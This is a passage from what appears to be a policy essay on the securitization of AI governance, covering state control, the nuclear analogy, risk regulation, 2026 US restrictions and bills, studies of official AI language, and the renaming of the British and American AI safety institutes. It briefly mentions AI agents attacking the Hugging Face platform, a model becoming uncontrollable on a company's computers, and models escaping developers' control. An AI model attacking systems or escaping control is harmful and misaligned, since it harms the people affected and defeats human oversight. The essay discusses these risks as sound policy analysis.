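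In early 2025 he saw few signs of a takeover. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget. President Trump talked almost entirely about civilian matters when he presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, although it was an easy chance to claim a strategic victory. The Chinese government was involved with AI companies about as much as with carmakers, and far less than with its military contractors.

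Leicht thought there were lasting reasons for this restraint. The atomic bomb might never have existed without the government, but companies can sell language models to ordinary customers, so investors pay for research that the state would otherwise have to fund, and competition keeps the companies from becoming complacent. A government takeover would make returns less certain and might drive investors away. He also thought that near-term models were worth much more to the economy than to the armed forces, because it is easier to make an AI agent reliable enough for an office than for a military operation. A takeover would also require heavy public spending and heavy interference in private business, and the technology investors and executives in Trump's coalition opposed both.

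Leicht acknowledged that an external shock could overcome these barriers. Such a shock came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model with exceptional hacking ability. By June, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, was describing a "securitisation of access to frontier AI". The barriers have so far prevented a takeover of AI research, but not state control over access.

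Why did so many people talk as if securitization were certain? Leicht accepts that they may simply be right, but he also thinks that many of them stood to gain:

- Leading AI developers could use close ties with the government, and expensive security, to shut out newer competitors.
- Companies that sell AI to the military could win contracts that support them for years.
- Safety advocates could not expect Republicans to regulate a commercial product, but might persuade them to make a strategic one safer.
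- Some people predicted a government takeover mainly as a way of saying that AI was about to become very powerful.

These motives may explain why people would repeat a doubtful prediction, but they don't show that the prediction is false. Some of the free-market investors Leicht hopes to win over have motives too, since they would profit from light regulation.

When the leading AI companies predict that security agencies will soon control AI, they also influence people with nothing to gain from the prediction. A policy group hears it and rewrites its proposals to fit, which is good political strategy if the shift is coming. But as more groups do this, more funding and draft policies are based on the prediction, and the next group has more reason to follow, even if no one has argued that security control would be a good idea.

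A securitizing actor asks an audience to accept a claim, and the audience can refuse, whereas a forecaster who calls the outcome inevitable implies that refusing would make no difference. Aschenbrenner insists that the Project is mainly a forecast, which leaves him open to this criticism, and Futerman had already made a similar one. Still, Leicht does not trace any government decision to claims of inevitability. The American measures of 2026 followed a real jump in hacking ability, which would probably have alarmed officials even if they had never read an essay about AGI.

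### Leicht's five costs

The first harm of securitizing AI is the loss of expert advice and democratic oversight. Officials can dismiss critics by saying that outsiders know nothing about the real, secret capabilities, and can deflect legislators by saying that the balance of risks and benefits is a matter of national security.

Leicht also calls securitization irreversible. Powerful people have reasons not to go back once information is secret, companies rely on defence contracts, and the Pentagon has a new budget to protect. "Irreversible" is too strong, since desecuritization does happen, but the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons information has lasted for decades, which supports Leicht's advice to be very sure before starting.

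His third and fourth concerns are international conflict over unequal access to AI and harm to the American AI industry. Countries without the best systems might go to war before a rival's lead became decisive, and government meddling could reduce competition and drive away capital. The restrictions of June 2026, which lasted only 18 days, provide some evidence on both. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the restrictions led allies to discuss a future in which they could not count on access to the most capable AI. The restrictions may also have helped AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia, according to several reports. Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5, one of the two restricted models, can do. However, trust between European and American cybersecurity specialists survived, so the episode damaged alliances less than Leicht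 might have feared.

The fifth drawback is new safety risks, because developers have more reason to cut corners when a commercial race becomes a military one. Critics of a national AGI project make a similar argument.

Leicht says little about the benefits of state control. He mentions that it might bring better security or coordination, but doubts even that. A reader who expects Chinese spies to steal the best American models will find this one-sided. Leicht would keep AI commercial for longer, have legislators treat its risks as a matter of civilian technology policy, and keep the debate public. He concedes that this would bring more chaos and uncertainty. He thinks that free-market conservatives, opponents of an arms race and safety advocates could unite behind it.

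### What the nuclear comparison gets wrong

Comparing AI to the atomic bomb makes it seem natural for security institutions to take over AI policy, and the comparison is now widespread. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. People who want to restrain AI also use the comparison when they look for lessons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or propose a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

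Rebecca Gibbons finds that the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons holds only in part. She thinks it helps show how much depends on single individuals. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The analogy also suggests a remedy, since members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, on the grounds that more than one person should decide.

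A nuclear missile can kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas the harm Gibbons has in mind comes later, when people use a released model to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons. She quotes two experts who see nothing in the nuclear field comparable to releasing a powerful capability that the public can use and improve.

Nuclear controls keep rare materials and a small number of weapons away from nearly everyone, whereas AI companies want as many customers as possible. Much of the work of preventing harm from AI therefore happens after release, when companies watch for misuse and repair their safeguards, and others fix the software that attackers might target. An isolated, closed research site is a poor model for this work. The nuclear comparison fits Aschenbrenner's scenario better, because the superintelligence he fears could give its owner a military advantage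 before any customer had used it.

Gibbons wants to give the government space and time to address the many threats that advanced AI may pose. She does not conclude that AI is harmless or that the government should leave it alone.

In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) distrusts historical comparisons more generally. He thinks people facing uncertainty tend to choose stories with reassuring endings. The superpowers managed the nuclear arms race and the West won the Cold War, so comparing AI to that period implies that AI will turn out well too. Lilian Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, calls the nuclear analogy counter-productive and recommends the Human Genome Project as a model instead. It is a better example of openness, but it also ended well, so Tooze's warning applies to it too.

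### Managing a risk instead of fighting a threat

People who reject emergency framing still need a way to deal with dangers that could be enormous. Olaf Corry (2012) theorized one in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*. Other scholars had argued that risk was becoming the new security, with governments making exceptional measures permanent and using them against hypothetical dangers. Corry replied that they were confusing two kinds of politics, securitization and what he called *riskification*. He later used the underlying distinction between threats and risks in his article with Hobson.

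Securitization calls for defence against a direct cause of harm. *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023) quotes Corry's definition of riskification as a plan "to govern the conditions of possibility for harm". Its measures are precautionary and meant to last, and many of them change the referent object itself to make it less vulnerable. For example, a town is defending itself when it calls in the army during a flood, and managing a risk when it stops building houses on the flood plain.

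Corry acknowledges that riskification has its own dangers, and his later worry about precautions with no obvious stopping point applies to it too. The line between securitization and riskification is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Morsut and Engen classify COVID-19 lockdowns and mask mandates as riskification, because the authorities explained them openly and the public saw them as legitimate. Yet many governments used emergency powers to impose lockdowns, and few peacetime measures have disrupted ordinary life so much. If lockdowns count as risk management, the distinction depends more on how openly a government acts than on how drastic its measures are.

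### One rule, two approaches

If the government took an emergency approach to releasing an AI model that is very good at hacking, it would treat the model as a weapon that enemies might use. A few officials would decide quickly, keep their evidence secret and cut off anyone they considered dangerous. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic was much like this, since it required a licence for any foreign user and did not explain the concern in detail. Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional law, objected that nationality is a poor guide to danger and that security depends on measures aimed at the risk itself. CEPA, an American think tank, thought the risk exaggerated and argued that the government should have released some of its secret evidence, if it had any.

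Riskification would begin before any particular model caused alarm. All large developers would have to test their models for hacking ability, publish their plans for managing it, let independent auditors check the results, and report serious incidents. The rules might restrict the most dangerous capabilities to vetted specialists. They would also cover potential targets of attack, for instance by requiring banks and hospitals to fix known security flaws. CEPA similarly suggests that the government require the use of AI tools to improve software and network security.

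The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026, would set national standards for AI developers. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, and they vary with the developer's size.

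An emergency order can stop a dangerous model within a day, but it doesn't fix the vulnerable software, and the next model may come from a country where the order doesn't apply. A risk rule lets a government prepare for the next model, but it can't by itself stop one that passes its audits and then turns out to be dangerous. A government that wants both kinds of protection needs a way to make emergency decisions under ordinary law.

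### Restrictions under law, or less government

Adam Conner leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which the center published, he accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the June order may even have been legitimate. He objects to a president controlling the release of models without a law from Congress and under a framework the public cannot read. Such a president could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's because the president's family had invested in the competitor.

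Conner wants Congress to hold hearings and then set clear requirements for frontier models. Congress might also give the executive branch the power to restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose any restriction, those affected could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These checks would apply whatever legal authority the government used, including export controls, and would also cover models whose weights anyone can download.

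A restriction under such a law could be drastic and still belong to ordinary politics in the Copenhagen School's sense, because it would follow published rules. But Conner does not settle how long "temporary" is, or how much the government must disclose when its evidence is a working method of attack. A congressional override may also be a weak check. In 2019 both houses voted to end the national emergency Trump declared over the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

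Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would keep AI in ordinary politics by limiting what the government does. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published four days before the order to Anthropic, he opposes both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns AI companies outright, and "soft" nationalization, in which it takes shares or part of the profits. He gives examples of the soft kind from the left and the right. Sanders, before announcing the bill to ban superintelligence, had argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies, and senior Trump officials had reportedly held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about a stake or a share of profits.

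According to Thierer, all these proposals assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He thinks competition is the best way to develop AI because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and a market lets many companies try them and find out. A government that co-owned AI systems would have to choose which companies to support and which technical solutions to develop. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply broadly.

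This is a good argument against public ownership, and American companies did reach the frontier through competition. It is less convincing about catastrophes, because trial and error works only if society can survive the errors, and a general law against hacking mostly punishes people after the damage is done. Thierer's approach makes most sense to people who think AI's failures will be limited, as CEPA does when it denies that AI is an existential threat.

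Conner and Thierer could both join Leicht's coalition against securitization, but it might not last. Conner's requirements for frontier models would apply to a handful of companies, whereas Thierer wants rules that apply to everyone. So they could both oppose a national AGI project but disagree on almost any bill meant to replace it.

### Can legislatures keep up?

Ordinary politics takes time, and AI may develop too quickly for it. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, reached the frontier in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing their models' break-ins. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described alarming developments as coming "seemingly by the day".

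Congress was much slower. A month after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, one of its supporters was still pressing for a committee to take it up in September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam also wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. In October they were still debating who should be in charge. If Aschenbrenner is right that an intelligence explosion would require life-and-death decisions every week, this pace would be too slow.

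But a legislature can decide in advance who may act in an emergency, on what evidence and for how long, so that officials can act within hours. American aviation law already works like this. In March 2019, after two crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order, without anyone having to claim that the nation's survival was at stake. It let the aircraft fly again 20 months later, after publishing the changes it required.

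Rasser proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which Congress would create an agency to review the security of frontier models and give it emergency powers designed for them. The agency would have proper funding and protection against capture by industry, and in time it and its allied counterparts might recognize one another's reviews. Rasser expects critics to say that companies or politicians would take control of it anyway. He replies that the present system is worse, because the June order followed a report by Amazon's researchers about flaws in Anthropic's safeguards, and the government had no trusted procedure for checking one company's claims about another. The critics' concern is reasonable, since the aviation regulator left much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing. But a public agency with written procedures is at least easier to investigate than a private conversation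 between an executive and a cabinet secretary.

It also matters who holds power over frontier models. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Mailyn Fidler and Matt Kristoffersen, 2026) compares three bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt frontier models. A bill by Senator John Kennedy, which the Senate blocked in September, would have left that power with private companies. The FRONTIER Act relies on the Commerce Department and independent auditors, and its sponsors argue that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". All three would go through Congress in the normal way, but the first would move AI further towards the security end of Leicht's spectrum. Fidler and Kristoffersen warn that people can invoke "cybersecurity" instead of thinking about such choices.

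Emergency powers with legal limits do not fully solve the problem of speed. Congress has to pass the law before the emergency, and officials will improvise until it does. A law written for hacking may also fit the next danger poorly. Most importantly, someone with the power to act has to notice the danger in time. If a model that seemed safe became uncontrollable within days on a company's own computers, an emergency order from a regulator or the president would probably come too late. A national AGI project would do better only if its own staff noticed the danger first.

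## Whether security language causes policy to change

Futerman and Leicht disagree about how governments should describe AGI, but both assume that the description affects what governments do. If it doesn't, choosing to frame AGI policy as protecting the nation, as protecting humanity or as ordinary politics mostly affects the wording.

In some cases the effect is certain. Unlike Sanders, an American president who declares a national emergency immediately gains special legal powers. Philosophers of language call this effect *illocutionary* because saying the words is itself the act. A *perlocutionary* effect is one the words have on listeners, such as frightening a legislator into voting for a bigger budget. In *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, Vuori (2025) uses this distinction to explain a long quarrel among securitization scholars, some of whom study how security speech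 changes rights and duties while others study how it persuades. According to Vuori, a researcher can work out the illocutionary force from the speech act alone, but not its effect on listeners.

Most claims about AGI can change policy only by persuading people. Aschenbrenner's essays gave nobody any legal authority, and neither did the Commission's recommendation to Congress. To know whether they mattered, a researcher has to find out whether they changed other people's minds.

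Wæver would not see this as a gap in the theory. According to Vuori, Wæver rejects the search for a formula in which certain inputs produce securitization and certain measures follow, because it would explain events by causes instead of by politics and the speaker's responsibility. That is a defensible way to study politics, but someone deciding whether to call AGI an emergency needs to know what is likely to happen afterwards.

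### Audiences, routines and experts

Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist, argued in a 2005 article that the success of a securitizing move depends on much more than its wording. In Vuori's summary, Balzacq sees securitization as a strategic practice whose outcome depends on the circumstances, the audience's culture and state of mind, and the power that the speaker and listeners bring to the exchange.

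A researcher applying Balzacq's approach to AI policy would start with the audience. The Commission was an official body, and its 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI cited a feared rival, but Congress still did not create the programme. The researcher would ask which committees had to agree, what their members already feared and what else they wanted to spend the money on. Another test is to compare responses to the same argument before and after a shock such as the AI break-ins of 2026. If legislators who ignored the argument in 2024 later gave it as their reason for a vote, the circumstances had probably changed its effect. But because no two situations are alike, a researcher can always explain a success or failure afterwards by picking out some feature of the context.

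The Paris School, associated with the French political scientist Didier Bigo, focuses less on speeches. Bigo studied how police forces, border agencies and intelligence services turned migration into a security problem through their daily work, by sharing databases, profiling travellers and competing for budgets. An issue can become a security matter this way without a dramatic announcement. *Securitisation and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) similarly criticized the Copenhagen School for concentrating on the speech of dominant actors and on the moment when they intervene.

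A researcher from the Paris School would look at organization charts, contracts and job advertisements in AI policy. They would want to know which agency receives a company's test results, and whether the people who read them come from intelligence or from consumer protection. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, say that growing awareness of AI's security risks has drawn in the US Department of Homeland Security, including its office for countering weapons of mass destruction. The Copenhagen School would say that warnings brought the office in. Bigo might reply that the office tends to find such weapons because its job is to look for them.

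Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum studied a field closer to AI in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), with the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia as their main case. They described three features of how people securitize computer networks. *Hypersecuritization* relies on scenarios in which one failure spreads through banks, power and transport until a whole society stops working. Officials make these scenarios believable by linking them to *everyday security practices*, such as being careful with passwords and email attachments. In *technification*, experts present the issue as one that only people with technical knowledge can judge, so that a political decision looks like a neutral finding.

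Technification is the most useful of these ideas for AI. Suppose a government institute tests a model, finds that it exceeds a threshold for hacking ability, and a minister restricts it. Even if the test is sound, somebody chose the threshold and decided what should happen above it, and a legislator who can't follow the test may not notice that there was a choice. Researchers should read technical evaluations as well as speeches and find out who set the thresholds. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, for example, followed a report by Amazon's researchers, and anyone studying only presidential speeches would have missed that report.

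### What governments say about AI

Studies of AI securitization have mostly analysed texts. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American "speech acts", a term they use for reports and articles as well as public statements. The texts came from government bodies, from technical organizations and experts, and from CNN and *The New York Times*. The researchers labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" was the most frequent, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135, while "threat" had 383.

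The researchers found two ways of speaking in the government texts, much like Corry's securitization and riskification. A *threat-based* text names an enemy and stresses urgency, while a *risk-based* text proposes precautions. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mainly risk-based, with "regulation" making up 20.32% of its codings and "militarization" 1.60%. The figures were 3.34% and 10.67% in a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president. The researchers also counted 696 references to China in that report. Two of the 25 texts treated AI as an ordinary political issue. Most of the technical and scientific texts made humanity the referent object, though Aschenbrenner's essays were among the exceptions.

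It is unclear why some documents use threat-based language and others use risk-based language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think each agency's language reflects its mandate. They also suggest that the president's politics may matter, since most threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and risk-based ones were more common under Biden. They call this idea inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on AI in federal agencies was closer to the risk-based documents. With only 25 texts, it is hard to compare the same agency under different presidents. The researchers also chose government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the sample cannot show how often officials talk about AI in other terms.

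Biden's order also shows that such counts, like Futerman's word counts, can miss the legal power behind a policy. The order used the language of risk management, and one of its rules required developers of the largest models to report their training and test results to the government. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that this rule could belong to normal politics, since drug and aircraft makers face similar requirements. But Biden imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a national defence law that Congress passed during the Korean War.

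Comparing countries could show whether a shared language leads to similar policies. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, analysed official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. These included the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They used semantic network analysis, which maps the words that tend to occur near one another. A program moved a window of 15 words or fixed phrases through the texts and measured how often two terms shared a window, using *normalized pointwise mutual information* (NPMI):

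NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means neither appears without the other.

Guo and Zhang then linked associated terms into a network for each jurisdiction. A term's *degree centrality* is the share of the other terms it is linked to. Its *eigenvector centrality* gives more weight to links with well-connected terms, and the researchers treat it as a clue to how a government carries out its policy.

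| Measure | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generative synthesis (0.484) |
| Closest term to "safety" (NPMI) | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimize, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that governments use the same words for different things. Two governments could therefore sign a declaration on AI safety without agreeing on what they had promised to make safe.

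The European result is well supported, since "health" occurs 83 times in the EU texts, usually near "safety". The American result is fragile because "robustness" and "reliability", the second-closest word to "safety", each seem to occur only once in the American texts. Guo and Zhang list a count of 15 for both words, which is the number of consecutive windows that a single occurrence falls into. "Privacy" occurs 72 times in the American texts and "security" 25 times, which suggests that many of the passages are about civil rights rather than national defence.

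The Chinese result has different problems. Guo and Zhang call *anquan* a "super-node" connecting technical and political matters, but Chinese uses the word for both safety and security, so some of the overlap comes from the language itself. "Safety" also has the same degree centrality, 0.286, in all three networks. *Anquan* is not an unusual bridge by *betweenness centrality* either, which measures how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others. It scores 0.051, compared with 0.093 for "safety" in the EU texts and 0.286 for "algorithm" in the Chinese ones.

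The broader idea may still be right. Guo and Zhang start from the view that all three jurisdictions have securitized AI, and ask what their institutions did next. If the same warning led to certification in Brussels and content controls in Beijing, the effect of security language would depend heavily on who acted on it. But the study can't show that the language had an effect, because many of its texts are the policies themselves. The legal terms in the AI Act, for example, don't show which arguments persuaded the people who passed it.

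The audience also has a different role in China. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) examines official discourse and argues that the central government was securitizing AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. A one-party state has less need to ask permission for extraordinary measures, so the main sign of successful securitization would be extra effort from these groups. Zeng attributes the security language to old anxieties about technology, the government's concern for its own survival, and great-power rivalry. Zeng argues that this language helps convince people at home but could make Chinese AI policy more inward-looking and seriously damage the industry.

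However, local governments and companies had other reasons to pursue AI, which promised growth whether or not anyone believed that the nation's security depended on it. In a 2025 account of Chinese AI policy, the Carnegie Endowment calls 2017 to early 2020 a "Go-Go Era", when the state pushed for rapid AI development and the economy grew by about 6.5% a year. China already had 48% of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017, the year its national AI plan appeared. The plan's appeals to security may have added to the boom, but they probably did not start it.

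### When a security claim about AGI should succeed

In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) tries to predict when securitization will work. Max distinguishes "low AGI", which companies build for the public, from "high AGI", which states build for defence and intelligence. The prediction draws on construal-level theory, a psychological theory that people think about distant things abstractly and nearby things concretely. Someone who works with a commercial model every day knows its mistakes and is harder to persuade that it endangers civilization. Hardly anyone has direct experience of a rival's secret military system, so people are less likely to resist frightening claims about it.

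The harder task is to persuade people that commercial AI belongs in the "high" category. Max gives three conditions that affect whether this succeeds:

- AI comes closer to giving its owner a decisive military advantage.
- Security agencies control who can see and discuss the most advanced work.
- Rivalry between states has already made the audience receptive to claims of threat.

Max regards the American controls on chip exports to China, introduced in October 2022, as a successful case of securitization. European governments have been less willing to treat commercial dealings with China as a threat, which Max attributes partly to European companies' good experiences there.

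Max calls for empirical tests, but the conditions must first be defined more precisely. The paper gives no threshold for the technology. Researchers could choose one, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and see whether audiences became more receptive soon after an AI system reached it. But a government might restrict such a system however people described it, so a positive result would not show that the description affected policy.

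The condition about access is partly circular, because secrecy is supposed to help securitization succeed but is also one of the extraordinary measures that securitization permits. Dates could help show whether secrecy or securitization came first. Max's account would gain support if agencies classified the work before legislators accepted that it concerned national survival. Researchers can measure rivalry through opinion polls or military spending, as long as they do not count the chip controls as both a sign of rivalry and a result of it.

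The claim about familiarity is the easiest to test. Researchers could give a random half of a group access to an advanced model for a few months, then ask everyone whether AI threatens the nation's survival. The claim has only limited support so far. Chatbots have become familiar, but most Americans in the Politico poll on AI still saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. Familiarity may only slow the spread of fear, or alarming new abilities may outweigh familiarity's effect, as the first condition allows.

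### Talk that causes policy and talk that accompanies it

Suppose a company announces a model that can hack into banks. Ministers call AI a threat to the nation within a week and restrict the model within a month. A researcher who collects documents from that month will find that security language and restrictions increased together.

The speeches may have persuaded officials who would otherwise have done nothing. The ministers may instead have decided in private and used security language afterwards because it was easy to defend. Or the model may have alarmed everyone so much that they would have restricted it without any speeches. The published texts could look the same in all three cases, so analysing more of them would not show which explanation is right.

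Security language can also result from an earlier policy. Congress created the NSCAI in 2018 to examine AI in relation to national security, so its reports discuss adversaries and military uses. The high count for "militarization" may therefore reflect a decision Congress had already made.

It is also hard to tell from a policy what security language a government used to justify it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a rule requiring AI companies to protect their model weights. The United States might introduce the rule to stop China from copying American models, but the rule would also keep the weights from terrorists. A government worried about a threat to humanity could pass the same rule. They conclude that the effects of securitization depend less on the referent object than on how governments describe the threat and what they do about it.

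The main rival explanation for the American restrictions of 2026 is that AI's real capabilities drove both the language and the policy. Aschenbrenner's essays and the Commission's recommendation date from 2024, but the government began to restrict frontier models in earnest only after Anthropic's announcement of April 2026. Events in China followed a similar order. According to Zeng's *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), ChatGPT's success made China anxious about losing ground and about threats to its ideology and regime, and the government responded with rules for generative AI.

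But governments can respond to the same capability in different ways. A model that is very good at finding security flaws is a reason to repair hospital software, to pay for more testing or to keep foreigners from using the model. The June 2026 order required a licence for foreign users, a natural choice for officials who think of the danger as a hostile state. Capabilities may explain when governments act, but how the threat is described helps explain which measures they choose. The evidence for this second claim is still thin, because officials who already distrusted China might have chosen the licence requirement whatever anyone said about AGI.

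Earlier claims may also have had a delayed effect. Vuori notes that even failed securitizing moves become part of the context for later ones. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect securitization to make the public more willing to accept radical policies. After two years of talk about a Manhattan Project, a licensing system may have looked moderate. If so, the talk had an effect even though nobody built the project, and a simple timeline would not show it.

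The chip controls of October 2022 are harder to explain by a sudden jump in capability. The NSCAI had recommended in 2021 that the United States use choke points in the supply chain to slow China's progress. When the government introduced the controls, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, specialists had seen alarming advances but most people had not. Officials were also worried about Chinese supercomputers and weapons. The dates are consistent with security arguments having influenced the policy, but they don't prove it.

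### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Public speeches and final orders come too late in the process to date a decision reliably. Researchers who use process-tracing reconstruct the decision from drafts, minutes and interviews, and look for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others. Balzacq's edited book on securitization uses process-tracing alongside discourse analysis, ethnographic research and content analysis.

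If officials had drafted a restriction before they heard the security claim, the claim cannot have caused the draft. If early drafts gave consumer protection as the reason and only the published version mentioned national survival, the security language probably justified the restriction rather than caused it. The best evidence that language mattered would be an official who opposed a restriction but supported it after a briefing about the threat from China, with no new test result in between. Many of the records needed to study the American measures of 2026 are secret, so researchers may have to wait a long time for them.

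They also need a finer measure of the outcome than success or failure. Vuori cites a scale by Georgios Karyotis and colleagues that runs from overwhelming failure through precarious, conflicted and durable success to overwhelming success. The short-lived restrictions of June 2026 might count as a precarious success, but a study that recorded only whether restrictions happened would put them in the same category as 80 years of nuclear secrecy.

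Experiments could test the narrower question of whether framing can change an adviser's preferences. Researchers could give congressional staff the same test results for an AI model, randomly assign them a warning about China, a warning about risks to humanity or no warning, and ask which measures they would support. Because the test results would be identical, any average difference between the groups would come from the framing. In a real decision, however, advisers would also hear from lobbyists, colleagues and voters.

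Comparing countries that describe similar capabilities differently would provide evidence from real decisions. In early 2023, several governments had to respond to ChatGPT. The Chinese government, worried about ideological control, regulated the content that generative AI could produce. Italy's data protection authority treated ChatGPT as a privacy problem and blocked it for about four weeks. The US federal government did neither. The product was much the same everywhere, so its capabilities can't explain the differences. But institutions might explain them better than language does, because a country with a strong privacy regulator is likely both to talk about privacy and to act on it.

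Even similar policies can have a cause that official language does not mention. Wu (2025) argues that the United States and China are partly converging on a fragmented approach to AI, with American states and Chinese local governments playing large roles. Wu attributes this to the technology industry, which increasingly acts as a co-regulator in both countries. Wu's argument does not necessarily contradict Guo and Zhang, since governments can divide up regulatory work in similar ways while regulating different things. But researchers comparing security language would have to account for the companies' influence.

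A model such as Kimi K3 would allow a better comparison because every government can download its weights at the same time. Researchers could choose countries with similar laws and AI industries, record how officials described the model before making any decision, and then see what they did. Following one institution over time would be better still, if its government changes the language while the institution's staff and legal powers stay much the same, as happened when Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025.

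## What the renaming of the AI safety institutes shows

Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. Both institutes tested advanced models, and neither had regulatory powers. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. If security language changes policy, the institutes' work should have changed along with their names. Britain's institute is the better test because it stayed in the same department, kept the same chair and still had no legal powers.

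### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the renaming on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of defence and foreign policy leaders. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave the AI Security Institute the task of studying serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. It would also work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

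The renamed institute's remit no longer included bias or freedom of speech. Kyle's statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), presented this as no real loss, because the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That isn't quite right, because the government's founding paper for the institute had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the harms it would test for, although these were never its main work. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) thought the rebranding achieved little because the institute had concentrated on extreme risks from the beginning.

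Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee in a letter that other parts of the department would continue the work on bias. He had also asked the institute to help lead the testing of models from every country, whether or not their developers published the weights. He did not name China, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model a few weeks earlier. In his statement to Parliament, he praised American companies for taking security risks seriously.

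Loss of control stayed in the mandate. Kyle ended the letter with a warning from the 2025 International AI Safety Report that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that Britain must not ignore this. Loss of control fits awkwardly under national security because no criminal or foreign state is behind it.

The referent object became narrower. In 2023 the government described the institute's mission as minimizing surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In 2025 Kyle spoke of protecting British citizens and those of allied countries.

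### The American institute loses both words

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the original American institute as an office for understanding AI's risks and advising on how to reduce them. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". The US Department of Commerce's announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), mentions national security four times but uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

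Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In the terms of securitization theory, he was accusing the previous administration of making a false security claim. He then gave the centre several national security tasks. The next day, Paulo Carvao, a researcher at Harvard, called the language "somewhat contradictory" (Carvao, 2025).

The centre's new tasks were to:

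- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and follow how widely people adopt foreign systems
- look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments
- help the United States dominate international AI standards.

Much of the institute's work continued after the renaming. The centre still made voluntary agreements with AI companies, wrote guidance and ran unclassified tests for risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. It also stayed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. Lutnick told it to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, but the institute had already set up a task force with all three in November 2024, under President Biden, to test AI for national security risks.

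The important omission was loss of control. Lutnick wanted the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", and his examples were all ways for people to misuse AI. The announcement did not forbid research on whether a model might escape its developers' control, but in 2025 a manager would have struggled to justify that research as work on a demonstrable risk, because no AI system had yet done serious damage that way.

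### A network with a neutral name

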